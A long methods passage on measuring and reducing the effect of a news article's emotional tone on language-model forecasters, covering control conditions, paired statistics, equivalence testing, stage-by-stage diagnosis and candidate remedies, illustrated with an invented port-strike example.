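| No article | The starting forecast |
| Placebo article | The effect of extra text alone |
| Neutral version | The effect of the article's facts |
| Reworded neutral version | The effect of rewriting alone |
| Alarmed and reassuring versions | The tone effect |
| Two neutral versions, each with one fact changed | Whether the forecaster responds to the article's content |

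The placebo should be neutral in tone and contain nothing that bears on the answer, such as a profile of the port's cargo trade. Suppose the Halvik forecaster answers 0.25 with no article, 0.28 with the placebo, 0.33 with the neutral version, 0.38 with the alarmed one and 0.27 with the reassuring one. Extra text accounts for 0.03 of the rise from 0.25 to 0.33, and the facts account for the other 0.05. The reassuring tone then lowers the forecast by 0.06, which cancels the rise the facts produced. A tester who had only the alarmed and reassuring forecasts would know the gap between them but not that the reassuring tone had cancelled the effect of the facts.

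With 100 questions, eight inputs per question and five runs per input, the test needs 4,000 forecasts. Some will fail because the model refuses or returns no readable number. If this happens more often after articles with an alarmed tone, leaving out the failures could bias the result. Jhang repeated each failed call once, then replaced any answers still missing with the values least favourable to the conclusion and recalculated the result.

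### One model call or the whole system

A tester can paste the article into a single prompt with search switched off, or can test a complete system that searches, filters, summarises and averages. The single prompt is cheaper and is enough to check whether the model responds to tone at all. Testing the complete system measures how much tone changes the forecast the user receives. This effect may be smaller than in the single prompt, because a filter can drop the article, or larger, because a final correction like the AIA system's can magnify any effect that remains.

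To test a complete system, the tester replaces the original article in the search results with one of the versions. Replaying saved results keeps all the other articles identical. Live search is closer to normal use because an agent can follow up on what it has read, but it adds noise and requires limits on which pages the agent can see. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites and later pages. A tone test would also have to block the original article.

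Suppose the rewritten article gets past the filter in 60 per cent of runs and has a tone effect of 0.05 when it does. The tone effect of the whole system is then 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The main figure should include every run, because dropping those in which the filter removed the article can bias the comparison. If the filter passes alarmed versions more often than reassuring ones, the remaining alarmed and reassuring forecasts will come from different mixes of questions.

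### Four measures

For each question, let *a* be the average forecast after the alarmed version and *r* the average after the reassuring version. The main measure is:

mean tone effect = average of (a − r) over all questions

In log-odds it becomes:

mean tone effect in log-odds = average of [ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(r/(1 − r))]

Suppose five runs after the alarmed Halvik article give strike probabilities of 0.35, 0.40, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.35, and five after the reassuring one give 0.25, 0.30, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.25. The averages are 0.38 and 0.27, so the tone effect is 0.11. In log-odds, the averages are about −0.49 and −0.99, and the effect is about 0.51 when calculated from the unrounded values. The odds of a strike are therefore about 1.66 times as high after the alarmed version, so the change of tone moved the forecast as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.66 would.

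Someone who acts on forecasts may care more about whether tone changes a decision. Suppose a shipping company reroutes its cargo when the chance of a strike reaches 0.35. The company would reroute after the alarmed article and not after the reassuring one. Over the whole set:

share crossing = questions with a and r on opposite sides of the threshold / all questions

Some forecasts near the threshold will cross it by chance, but chance crossings should go equally often in each direction, so it helps to count the directions separately. If 14 of 100 questions cross, 10 with the alarmed forecast on the higher side and 4 with the reassuring one, the split is only weak evidence that tone matters, because a split at least that uneven would happen about 18 per cent of the time if tone had no effect.

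The last measure ignores direction and asks how far forecasts move:

excess movement = average of |a − r| − average of |x₁ − x₂|

Here x₁ and x₂ are averages from separate sets of runs of the same version, so the second term is the noise floor. Each must average as many runs as *a* and *r* do, because averaging more runs reduces noise.

The subtraction is necessary because absolute movement is above zero even when tone has no effect. If chance makes the alarmed forecast 0.06 higher on one question and 0.06 lower on the next, the average difference is zero but the average absolute difference is 0.06. Adding more questions won't reduce the average absolute difference. If repeated forecasts from the same input are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, two runs will differ by 2 × 0.05/√π, or about 0.056, on average. This is why Lu and Zhang reran their forecasters on unchanged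 inputs before interpreting any shift.

Excess movement understates small effects. Suppose tone raises every forecast by 0.05 and the noise is as before. The average absolute difference between single forecasts rises only from 0.056 to 0.070, an excess of 0.014. Squaring the differences before averaging them avoids the problem. The average squared difference is 0.0075 with the tone effect and 0.0050 without it, and the square root of the gap is 0.05. A tester who wants to know the typical size of effects in either direction should report this square root as well as excess movement.

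### From one question to a hundred

The five runs of each Halvik version differ little among themselves, so the gap of 0.11 is unlikely to be chance. But it was measured on only one pair of articles about one strike. Another thousand runs would make the estimate for that pair more precise, but wouldn't show how framing affects forecasts based on other news.

Now suppose a tester has 100 questions, with one forecast per version, and the tone effects average 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions:

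standard error = 0.10 / √100 = 0.01

95 per cent interval = 0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.01, or about 0.02 to 0.06

The interval excludes zero, so on average, the forecaster responds to the change of version. The range from 0.02 to 0.06 is an estimate of the average effect, not the range in which most questions' effects fall. With a standard deviation of 0.10, many questions will have negative differences.

This calculation finds the difference between the two forecasts for each question, then averages those differences. The tester could instead compare the average of all the alarmed forecasts with the average of all the reassuring ones, as if they came from unrelated questions. But some events are likelier than others, and that variation would add noise to the comparison. If forecasts vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error would be about 0.028 and the interval would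 run from −0.015 to 0.095. Because that interval includes zero, the tester would miss the effect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows the same benefit from pairing when comparing models' accuracy. On a test of 164 programming problems, a gap between models must be about 11 percentage points to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing the answers and averaging repeated runs reduces that to between 2 and 4 points.

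The number in the square root must be the number of questions, not forecasts. If the tester runs each version ten times, there are 1,000 pairs of forecasts but only 100 questions. Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.0032. If half of the variance in single differences comes from run-to-run noise, the correct figure is about 0.0074, more than twice as large. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, warns about this error with repeated samples.

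Questions that share an article aren't independent either. An unusually grim phrase in the Halvik article could affect the forecasts of the strike, the pay deal and the ballot together, so those three questions should count as one unit. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error. Many of Kaplan's questions came in six paraphrases, which a model tends to answer alike, so Kaplan calculated the intervals by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases.

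Kaplan also ran a check that someone testing the effect of tone could copy. Each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice, and Kaplan analysed the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. On the questions about self-interest, the 95 per cent interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, as expected by chance. A tester can likewise label two batches of neutral runs "alarmed" and "reassuring" at random, and if the analysis keeps finding an effect, something is wrong with the analysis.

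### How many questions the test needs

A common standard is to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the 5 per cent significance level. The number of questions required is then:

n = (2.8 × standard deviation / effect)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80 per cent chance of detection. With a standard deviation of 0.10, detecting an effect of 0.05 requires (2.8 × 0.10 / 0.05)², or about 32 questions. An effect of 0.02 requires about 196, or about 263 for a 90 per cent chance of detection. Detecting a similar shift through Brier scores requires thousands of resolved questions.

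Repeated runs reduce the number of questions, but only up to a point. Suppose again that run-to-run noise makes up half of the variance of 0.01, and real differences between questions make up the other half. With *K* runs of each version, Miller's formula becomes:

n = 2.8² × (0.005 + 0.005/K) / effect²

To detect an effect of 0.02, a study needs 196 questions with one run per version, or 118 with five. Five runs raise the total number of forecasts from 392 to 1,180, but this is often worthwhile because checking an article takes far more work than running a model again. No number of runs would reduce the number of questions needed below 98.

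The evidence on how much noise to expect is mixed. Wang found that variation between runs usually exceeds variation between questions when models answer the same test. Kaplan also attributes most of the noise to the models' own randomness. In Jhang's data, however, the response to a new fact varied much more between scenarios than between runs, and the published figures imply that noise made up less than a tenth of the variance in the first three configurations. Answers marked right or wrong may be noisier than probabilities, which would explain part of the disagreement. But tone effects may vary less between questions than responses to facts do, so noise could matter more in a tone test than it did for Jhang. A pilot with a few dozen spare questions would give a better estimate than any of these studies.

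### Claiming that tone has no meaningful effect

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that tone has no effect. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (2026) that the same result can come from a negligible effect or from too little data. An equivalence test can show that the effect is too small to matter, although no test can show that it is exactly zero.

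The tester first chooses the smallest average effect that would matter, say 0.03 in either direction. Two tests then check whether the data rule out an effect of +0.03 or more and an effect of −0.03 or less. If the data rule out both at the 5 per cent level, the effect counts as negligible. Equivalently, the tester can check that the 90 per cent interval lies entirely between −0.03 and +0.03. The interval is 90 per cent, not 95, because each test allows a 5 per cent error on one side.

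Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes four possible results from combining this procedure with an ordinary significance test. With a standard deviation of 0.10 and a bound of 0.03, they could look like this:

| Mean tone effect | Questions | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | 100 | 0.020 to 0.060 | 0.024 to 0.056 | There is an effect, and it may be large enough to matter |
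| 0.005 | 100 | −0.015 to 0.025 | −0.011 to 0.021 | Any average effect is too small to matter |
| 0.005 | 25 | −0.034 to 0.044 | −0.028 to 0.038 | Inconclusive |
| 0.010 | 900 | 0.003 to 0.017 | 0.005 to 0.015 | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |

The two middle rows have the same average effect, and neither is significant, but only the one with 100 questions supports a claim that tone hardly matters. Showing that an effect is smaller than 0.02 takes slightly more data than detecting an effect of 0.02. For an 80 per cent chance of success, the former requires about 214 questions if the true effect is zero, and the latter requires 196.

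Testers need a reason for the bound they choose. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses five percentage points because the tiers of models it compares differ by 30 to 48 points, and it repeats the test with bounds of three and seven points. Someone testing the effect of tone could similarly set the bound at a tenth of the forecaster's response to an important fact. Someone who uses forecasts to make decisions could choose the smallest shift in a forecast that would regularly change their decisions.

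The tester also has to choose the bound before seeing the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes a bound chosen in advance from one calculated afterward as the narrowest range that contains the interval. A tester with 100 questions and a mean of 0.005 can always report that the data exclude effects beyond 0.021. But calling the forecaster "equivalent within 0.021" would suggest that the tester had chosen 0.021 in advance.

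### Averages and rounding

Even with a properly chosen bound, an equivalence test can be falsely reassuring if effects in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the average tone effect is +0.06 on 50 questions about bad outcomes and −0.06 on 50 questions about good outcomes, with a standard deviation of 0.08 within each group. Across all 100 questions, the average effect is zero, the standard deviation is 0.10, and the 90 per cent interval runs from −0.016 to 0.016. The forecaster passes the test with a bound of 0.03, although tone moves the average forecast in each group by 0.06.

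Each combination of outcome valence and starting forecast therefore needs its own interval, and any claim of equivalence has to hold in every group. Kaplan had a similar problem in a preliminary run, where the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change after harmful training but two of the seven clearly shifted. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two, because the largest of several results tends to overstate the true effect.

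Testing several groups also raises the chance of a false positive. With four independent groups and no real effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5 per cent level is about 19 per cent. Holm's correction, one of two that *evalci* offers, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The tester should name the groups before seeing the forecasts and correct for all of them, including those with no significant effect.

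Rounding causes a different problem. If a forecaster answers only in multiples of 0.05 and its underlying estimates are spread evenly, a shift of 0.02 in those estimates will leave 60 per cent of pairs identical and make the other 40 per cent differ by 0.05. The average difference will still be 0.02, but the median will be zero. If the model also favours a few round numbers, even the average can be wrong.

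The share of identical answers is therefore worth reporting. In Jhang's experiment, the two small local models repeated their earlier probability in 16 to 29 per cent of cases after reading a sentence written to change it. Some of those forecasts may have been unable to move further, because many answers were already 5 per cent or lower, or 95 per cent or higher. Asking for decimals may reduce the number of identical answers, although a model can still answer 0.30 every time.

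Answers of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so the tester needs a rule for replacing them. If a forecast moves from 0 to 0.02 and the tester replaces the 0 with 0.01, the shift in log-odds is 0.70. Replacing it with 0.001 makes the shift 3.01, which is large enough for one question to dominate a small set. The tester should set the rule before the test and report the result in probabilities, which needs no such rule, alongside the result in log-odds.

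### A forecaster that ignores the news

A forecaster that ignores the article will pass every equivalence test in every group, even though it is useless for forecasting from news. To detect this, the tester changes a fact that should affect the forecast, keeps the tone neutral, and checks whether the forecast changes.

In the Halvik article, changing one word moves the strike ballot from 14 February to 14 March, after the question's closing date. A strike before 1 March should then look much less likely. To test movement in the other direction, the tester can change Ida Brandt's quotation from "A strike is possible, but nobody here wants one" to "A strike is likely, and most people here want one". Everything else stays as it was. Then:

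fact effect = forecast after the change that favours a strike − forecast after the change that counts against it

Jhang's experiment used the same arrangement, with one strengthening and one weakening sentence for each scenario. If the Halvik forecaster gives 0.52 and 0.12, the fact effect is 0.40. The tone effect of 0.11 is a little over a quarter of that, which helps readers judge whether 0.11 is large. The ratio depends on which facts the tester chose, so the report should include the changed sentences.

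A small tone effect is reassuring only if the fact effect is clear. If both effects are close to zero, the forecaster probably isn't using the article. It may be relying on a market price, or a filter may have removed the text. A forecaster that responds to the article's tone but not its facts is worse than one that ignores the article.

If a forecast responds to a dramatic change of fact, the forecaster has read the article, but the test may still be unable to detect a small effect. Kaplan addressed this by training models on sets with between 1 and 100 per cent harmful advice to find the smallest share that the measurements could detect. Someone testing tone could similarly raise the port's offer from 3 per cent to 4, then 6, then 9. If the test detects the response to an offer of 4 per cent, its failure to detect a tone effect is stronger evidence that any such effect is small. Human forecasters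 could say in advance which changes should matter and roughly how much.

### How this differs from consistency checks

An older way to find errors in forecasts without waiting for outcomes is to check whether the forecasts contradict one another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasters against ten rules of probability. One rule requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1, and another requires the same answer to two wordings of a question. A forecaster failed a check when its contradiction was at least as bad as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, a leading reasoning model at the time, failed the check on opposites 58 per cent of the time and the check on rewording 56 per cent.

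Paleka and colleagues measured a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against both forecasts. For two forecasts *a* and *r* of the same event, the formula works out as:

guaranteed profit = −2 ln[√(ar) + √((1 − a)(1 − r))]

The formula gives 0.014 for the two Halvik forecasts, 0.38 and 0.27. This is above the check's failure threshold of 0.01, so the forecasts would have failed if they had come from two wordings of one question. However, the formula ignores which forecast is higher, and random variation also produces a positive figure, so it needs a noise floor, just as absolute movement does.

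A forecaster can pass a consistency check, which changes the question, and still fail a tone test, which changes the evidence, or the reverse. Suppose it gives a strike a probability of 0.38 and no strike 0.62 after the alarmed article, then 0.27 and 0.73 after the reassuring one. Both pairs add up to 1, but the tone effect is 0.11. Another forecaster might give 0.40 and 0.70 after both versions. Those probabilities add up to 1.10, so it fails the consistency check each time but shows no tone effect.

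Both kinds of test have the weakness that the changed-fact control addresses. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster answering 50 per cent to every question would pass several of their checks, including those on opposites and rewording. Consistency also did not reliably indicate accuracy. Across forecasters, failures of a check on conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on one set of questions, but for the check on opposites the correlation was 0.60 on that set and −0.36 on another.

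More recently, Yuan and colleagues made forecasts much more consistent by training a model to read a group of related forecasts, along with the reasoning behind each, and revise them together. On ForecastBench questions, this reduced three measures of contradiction by 82 to 90 per cent and improved the Brier score by 9.3 per cent. When they asked a model without this training to reconcile the forecasts, it removed every contradiction they measured but made the forecasts less accurate, worsening the Brier score by 4 per cent.

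They did not vary the tone of the news, so it is unclear whether the method would reduce the effect of tone. It could help if some forecasts in a group were based on calmer articles. But if every forecast was based on the same report, written in an alarmed tone, the revised forecasts could agree perfectly and all be too high.

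## Finding where the effect arises and reducing it

A tone effect can start at any stage from the search to the final average, and a remedy at the wrong stage may do nothing. For example, if a relevance filter keeps articles with an alarmed tone and drops reassuring ones, telling the forecasting model to ignore tone won't restore the dropped articles.

### Changing tone at one stage

To find which stage causes the effect, the tester runs the system on the neutral version of the article and saves each stage's output. The tester then changes the tone at one stage and uses the saved neutral outputs for the others.

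| Stage | What differs between the two runs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The version in the search archive | If the search finds the article, the neutral rating and summary follow |
| Relevance rating | The version that the rating model reads | The article always reaches the rating model, and the neutral summary follows if it passes |
| Summary | The version that the summarising model reads | The article always passes the filter |
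| Reasoning | The tone of a summary written by hand | The facts in that summary |
| Aggregation | The rule for combining forecasts | The saved forecasts |

Suppose the whole system gives the Halvik strike a probability of 0.41 after the alarmed article and 0.33 after the reassuring one. Changing the tone only at retrieval makes no difference, changing it only at the rating stage produces a gap of 0.01, and changing it only at the summary stage produces a gap of 0.07. The summarising model may have kept different facts from the two versions, or it may have kept the same facts and passed on the tone. To distinguish these, the tester rewrites both summaries in the same neutral style without adding or removing any facts. If the gap shrinks from 0.07 to 0.04, the remaining 0.04 comes from the choice of facts and the other 0.03 came from the wording.

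The gaps from separate stages may not add up to the gap for the whole system, because the stages interact. For example, if the filter removes an article, its alarming tone can't affect the summary.

Retrieval and rating are easy to test because the tester can compare the search ranks and relevance scores of the two versions of an article without making any forecasts. A small difference matters if it causes the filter to keep one version and drop the other.

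A stricter relevance filter can let through a larger share of invented articles. In Lu and Zhang's experiments, invented articles had an average relevance score of 5.8, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones. One forecaster kept up to ten articles that scored at least 4, and an average of 4.1 of the ten were invented. Another kept up to five that scored at least 5, and an average of 3.7 of the five were invented. The stricter forecaster was more accurate on ordinary news, but the invented articles changed its forecasts more, even though its prompt also included an instruction to discount speculative coverage. If articles written in an alarmed tone get higher relevance scores than calm ones, a strict filter could increase their share in the same way.

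Testing the aggregation stage needs no new model calls either, because the tester can recalculate the result from the saved forecasts using a mean, a median, or the system's own rule, with or without any final correction.

None of these rules can remove a bias that all the runs share. Let *b* be the shift that tone causes in every run, σ the standard deviation of the random variation between runs, and *n* the number of runs. The expected squared distance between the average forecast and the forecast that the facts support is:

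b² + σ²/n

If *b* and σ are both 0.05, this is 0.0050 for one run, 0.00275 for ten and about 0.0025 for a hundred. More runs remove nearly all of the random part but don't change *b*², so the system's forecast converges on a value five points too high.

### Sentiment in summaries

The summary stage is worth checking because models often change the sentiment of a text when they summarise it. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86 per cent of cases, averaged across the models and both kinds of text. For the interviews alone, the rate was between 22 and 26 per cent.

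When the interviews were summarised, most changes in tone were between negative and neutral. Depending on the model, 9 to 13 per cent of summaries turned a negative interview neutral, and 7 to 9 per cent turned a neutral one negative. Reversals between positive and negative were rare. A summarising model could therefore weaken a tone effect by removing an article's alarmed tone, or create one by making a neutral article sound negative.

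Labelling errors probably account for some of the 21.86 per cent. In the peer review of the same study, under the title *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the team reported that GPT-4o-mini's labels matched star ratings for 92 per cent of 500 product reviews. If it mislabels 8 per cent of texts and its errors are independent, at least one label will be wrong in about 15 per cent of text-summary pairs, even when every summary is faithful. The errors are probably not independent, since a text that is hard to label is likely to have a summary that is too, so false changes should occur in fewer than 15 per cent of pairs.

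The team also tested two newer models on the interviews and found higher rates, 41.9 per cent for Gemma 3 27B and 45.9 per cent for a small Qwen3 model. One reviewer objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison, so it is unclear whether people would do better. The labels also don't separate changes of wording from missing facts. In a follow-up, people chose to buy a product about 84 per cent of the time after reading a summary that had wrongly turned a review positive, and 52 per cent of the time after reading the original review. The summaries may have had this effect because they left out complaints.

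### Why the written reasoning is weak evidence

A forecaster's explanation can omit what changed the forecast, so reading it may not reveal the cause, though it seems easier than rerunning each stage. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed source articles from the prompts of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. In 23 per cent of the cases where removal changed the forecast greatly, the reasoning did not change accordingly. The sizes of the changes in the forecast and in the reasoning had a correlation of only 0.22.

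The reasoning was much more informative when the team inserted fabricated evidence, concealing the fabrication's influence in only 2.9 per cent of cases. But tone may behave more like the removed articles, because it gives the model no new claim to cite. A model that raises its forecast after reading "a date now looming over the harbour" can attribute the rise to the ballot date, which is in every version of the article.

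The tone effect may also arise before the model starts to reason. When Sarfati and colleagues forced a larger model from the same family to answer before reasoning, they could mostly recover the answer and confidence it would later give. A tester can use this method to separate the effect that arises while the model reads the article from any that reasoning adds. If the tone effect is 0.09 in the forced answers and 0.10 after full reasoning, most of it arose during reading, and new instructions about how to reason may not help much.

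Another option is to look inside the model with probes, which are small classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes that followed changes in the model's behaviour better than its reasoning did, with a correlation of 0.57, and predicted the direction of the change in 84 per cent of cases. Probes require access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have. The experiments did not vary tone, and the questions called for short written answers with a confidence level, not the probability that the answer is yes.

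An explanation can still suggest what to test. If it mentions "growing alarm", the tester can delete the phrase that conveyed the alarm and run the forecast again.

### Remedies and where researchers have tested them

No published study has measured whether any of the remedies below reduces the effect of an article's tone on forecast probabilities. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks, and the forecasting studies varied something other than tone.

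| Remedy | Task in the published test | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing articles to a list of facts | None | One model call per article |
| Neutral rewriting | Detecting fake news | One model call per article, plus training |
| Stating both complementary probabilities | Advice on risky decisions | Almost none |
| Revising an answer after seeing the opposite framing | Questions about social stereotypes | Three more model calls |
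| One forecast per article, then the median | Forecasting with invented articles added | One forecast per article |
| Starting from a market price | Forecasting what companies will say | A market on the same question |
| Supplying price history | Trading Bitcoin | A record of past prices |

The choice of remedy depends on where the effect arises. A fact list made after the relevance filter can't correct a bias in the filter, and taking the median of several forecasts can't make up for a fact that the summary omits in every run.

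### Reducing the article to facts

The most direct remedy is to give the forecaster a list of the article's claims instead of the article itself. A model extracts each claim with its source and certainty, as in the seven-item list for the Halvik article.

The list should replace the article rather than be added to it. When Khaybullina asked Phi-3.5-mini whether a company's earnings had beaten expectations, it was right 84 per cent of the time. But its forecast score moved by only 7 percentage points when the earnings changed, compared with 45 when the tone of the added comment changed. Pointing out the facts to such a model would probably not be enough if it could still see the emotional text.

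The model that makes the list still reads the emotional version, so it might list the union's past ballots when the article is reassuring and omit them when it is alarming. The tester should compare the lists from both versions before using them. Extraction takes one model call per article, but in a system that already summarizes articles it can replace that step, so the total compute may hardly change.

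A fact list also discards any useful information in the tone. A tester who has measured how well tone predicts outcomes can restore that information with a numerical adjustment, for example by adding 0.10 to the forecast's log-odds after an alarmed article.

### Rewriting the article in a neutral tone

Neutral rewriting keeps the article as prose but removes the emotion. The best evidence on it comes from Tahmasebi and colleagues' work on fake news. When they tested Llama-3.1-8B without further training, neutralising the PolitiFact articles lowered its macro-F1 from 72.7 to 59.3. The share of fake articles it detected fell from 49 to 36 per cent, presumably because it had used emotional writing as a cue.

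Their AdSent system also trains the same Llama model on neutralised articles, and neutralises each new article before the model judges it. AdSent scored 87.8 on the neutralised PolitiFact articles and 78.3 on the neutralised GossipCop ones, compared with 59.3 and 48.7 for the untrained model. It scored only slightly higher, 89.9, on the original PolitiFact articles.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from neutral wording, because the paper compares AdSent with an untrained Llama and with other trained models, but not with a Llama trained on the original articles. Ordinary training on the task might have produced much of the improvement.

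A forecasting version would train a model on neutralised news and the outcomes of resolved questions. OpenForesight, the dataset that Sarfati and colleagues used, would be suitable because it has about 52,000 training questions with retrieved articles. But someone would have to neutralise all those articles and check that this preserved the facts. Although 360 training articles were enough for PolitiFact, forecasting is harder and may need many more.

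Neutral rewriting can also delete evidence. *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (2026) gives "could worsen" as an example of a phrase whose uncertainty affects its sentiment. Suppose the Halvik article includes the sentence "Members are furious and the dispute could worsen, Brandt said." A rewriting model might turn this into "Brandt commented on the dispute." This removes the members' anger, which was evidence about how they would vote, and a warning from someone in a good position to know.

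The two emotional versions of the article would then produce similar forecasts partly because both had lost the same evidence. A tester who measured only the tone effect would count this as a success. It is safer to tell the rewriting model to remove the writer's own emotion and keep any feelings or predictions the article attributes to other people.

The rewriting model may introduce a slant. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that when models revised essays about self-driving cars, they increased positive language by 37 to 54 per cent. In one example, the model removed the discussion of the cars' drawbacks. These were general revisions, not requests for a neutral tone, but a rewriting model with the same tendency would make bad news sound better and could lower forecasts of bad outcomes generally.

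Instructing the summarising model takes much less work than rewriting, but it achieved little in Alessa and colleagues' study. They told Llama-3-8B to be unbiased and not to alter the sentiment of the text. The share of summaries with changed sentiment fell from 21.9 to 21.0 per cent on news interviews and rose from 14.5 to 15.2 per cent on product reviews. Making the model less likely to choose negative words reduced the rate on reviews to 13.6 per cent, but the share of summaries that favoured the opening of the text over the middle rose from 7.0 to 18.4 per cent. This method would also be a poor choice for forecasting, because a summary of bad news needs negative words.

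### Showing both sides of a probability

When a text states a probability, the system can add its complement. The text then reads "a 60 per cent chance of success and a 40 per cent chance of not succeeding", whether the original gave only the first figure or only the second. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 32 scenarios at four levels of probability, with three models and three runs of each prompt. They compared it with a prompt that told the model to work out both probabilities itself and base its advice on them.

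| Input | Advice changed with the wording | Mean rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational prompt | 34.20% | 0.363 |
| Told to work out both probabilities | 22.83% | 0.154 |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.68% | −0.010 |

When the prompt stated both probabilities, changing the wording changed the models' advice about as often as repeating an identical prompt did. This is not very surprising, because the added text gives the model the same information whichever wording the user chose. The more useful finding is that adding this text worked much better than asking the model to correct for the wording.

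The remedy adds only a few words, but it has a narrow use in forecasting. If the Halvik article quoted a mediator who saw "a 30 per cent chance of failure", the remedy would help. It would not help with "a date now looming over the harbour", which has no complement to state. Zhang and colleagues also caution that advice can be consistent and still be bad.

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) describes a broader method, in which a model answers a question, rephrases it in the opposite framing, writes guidelines for a consistent answer, and then revises its first answer. This takes four model calls instead of the usual one. On a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes, it reduced the gap between positive and negative framings by an average of 92 per cent across eight models.

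The correct answer to every question in that test was "unknown", so anything that made the models more cautious would have reduced the gap. The equivalent in forecasting would be moving probabilities toward 0.5 or the base rate, which would shrink both the tone effect and the response to facts. The method also depends on all of its steps. When Lim and colleagues kept only the final revision, the gap for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about gender grew from 3.9 to 5.1 points, whereas the full method reduced it to 2.5.

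A simpler adaptation for news would be to rewrite each incoming article in the opposite tone, forecast from both versions and average the results. An alarming article and its reassuring counterpart would then produce nearly the same pair of inputs, so tone should have almost no effect on the average if the rewrites are good. This doubles the number of forecasts, and any error in the rewrites would affect the average.

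### One forecast per article

A system can make a separate forecast from each article and take the median, instead of giving the model all the articles at once. Lu and Zhang did this with one of their small-model forecasters and included one forecast made with no article. On ordinary news, the Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222. They attribute the gain to removing the forecaster's tendency to give higher probabilities when it read more articles.

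The forecaster's accuracy was poor before the improvement. The same model scored 0.159 with no news, and always answering 0.15, the share of questions that resolved yes, would have scored better, at 0.127. With the method, the news reduced this forecaster's accuracy less but still did not improve it. A stronger forecaster that benefits from comparing articles might lose accuracy with the method, because no single forecast could combine a ballot date from one report with the union's rules from another.

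The median also partly protected the forecast against misleading text. One invented article moved the forecast by 0.03, compared with 0.13 in the usual system. Five invented articles moved it by 0.13, compared with 0.22 in the usual system. The median moved more with five because they often supplied most of its roughly seven forecasts.

The same limit would apply to tone. Suppose the forecast of the Halvik strike is 0.25 with no article and 0.28, 0.30, 0.32, 0.34, 0.35 and 0.38 with six neutral articles. The median of all seven forecasts is 0.32. If the last two articles are alarmed instead, and alarm adds 0.10 to each forecast, the median is still 0.32. If all six are alarmed, the median rises by the full 0.10, to 0.42. A frightening event usually gets frightening coverage everywhere, so the median would offer the least protection at the start of a crisis.

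### Starting from a price

In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to use a market price in a forecast. They took 856 questions from the prediction market Kalshi about whether a company would say a particular word on its next earnings call. They gave GPT-5.1 news and the transcript of the previous call, and in most cases also the market price from a week before the upcoming call.

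| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| News and transcript, no price | 0.1991 |
| Price added as plain text | 0.1674 |
| Model told to start from the price and update it | 0.1470 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% market price, 30% updated forecast | 0.1392 |

The model clearly did better when it was told how to use the price. But it still did worse than the price alone, and the mixture beat the price by only 0.001. When the model and the market were on opposite sides of 0.5, the market was closer to the outcome in 42 of 70 cases.

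Kim and colleagues did not vary tone, but if the market price is the same in both runs, their mixture would reduce a tone effect of 0.11 to 0.033 and a fact effect of 0.40 to 0.12. The forecaster would respond less to all news, but its sensitivity to tone relative to facts would not change. The weaker response to facts may be acceptable if the price is recent and traders have already taken the facts into account, but it is a serious loss if the price is a week old and the union announced its ballot this morning. Many questions, including the one about Halvik, may have no market.

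Past data can serve a similar purpose. Liu and colleagues gave their Bitcoin trading system a short summary of the previous 30 days of prices, including returns, volatility and unusual movements. The summary also described similar earlier periods and what followed them. Misleading news changed the system's decisions on 18.33 per cent of days with the summary, down from 26.67 per cent without it, although the drop could be due to chance.

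With the price summary, altered stories also made up a smaller share of what the system retrieved, 41.66 per cent compared with 69.00 per cent without it. Exposure to misleading news fell by about 40 per cent, while changed decisions fell by only about 31 per cent, so the results don't show that the system became less sensitive to the altered stories it did read. For a strike forecast, the equivalent of price history would be a table of past disputes and their outcomes, which takes more work to compile than a series of prices.

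### Testing again after the change

Testers should evaluate a remedy on questions and articles they did not use to choose it. If they tried seven remedies on the same hundred questions and kept the best, luck probably contributed to its result. They should also rerun the original system alongside the changed one, because the underlying model may have changed since the first test. Both systems should run from start to finish, since a later stage can undo the remedy. For example, a summarising model could add gloomy wording to an article that the system has just neutralised.

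The retest checks whether the tone effect has shrunk, whether the model responds to changed facts as strongly as before, and whether its forecasts are at least as accurate. The following invented results show why all three checks are necessary.

| Measure | No remedy | Fact list | Neutral rewriting | 70% weight on a market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tone effect | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
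| Mean fact effect | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
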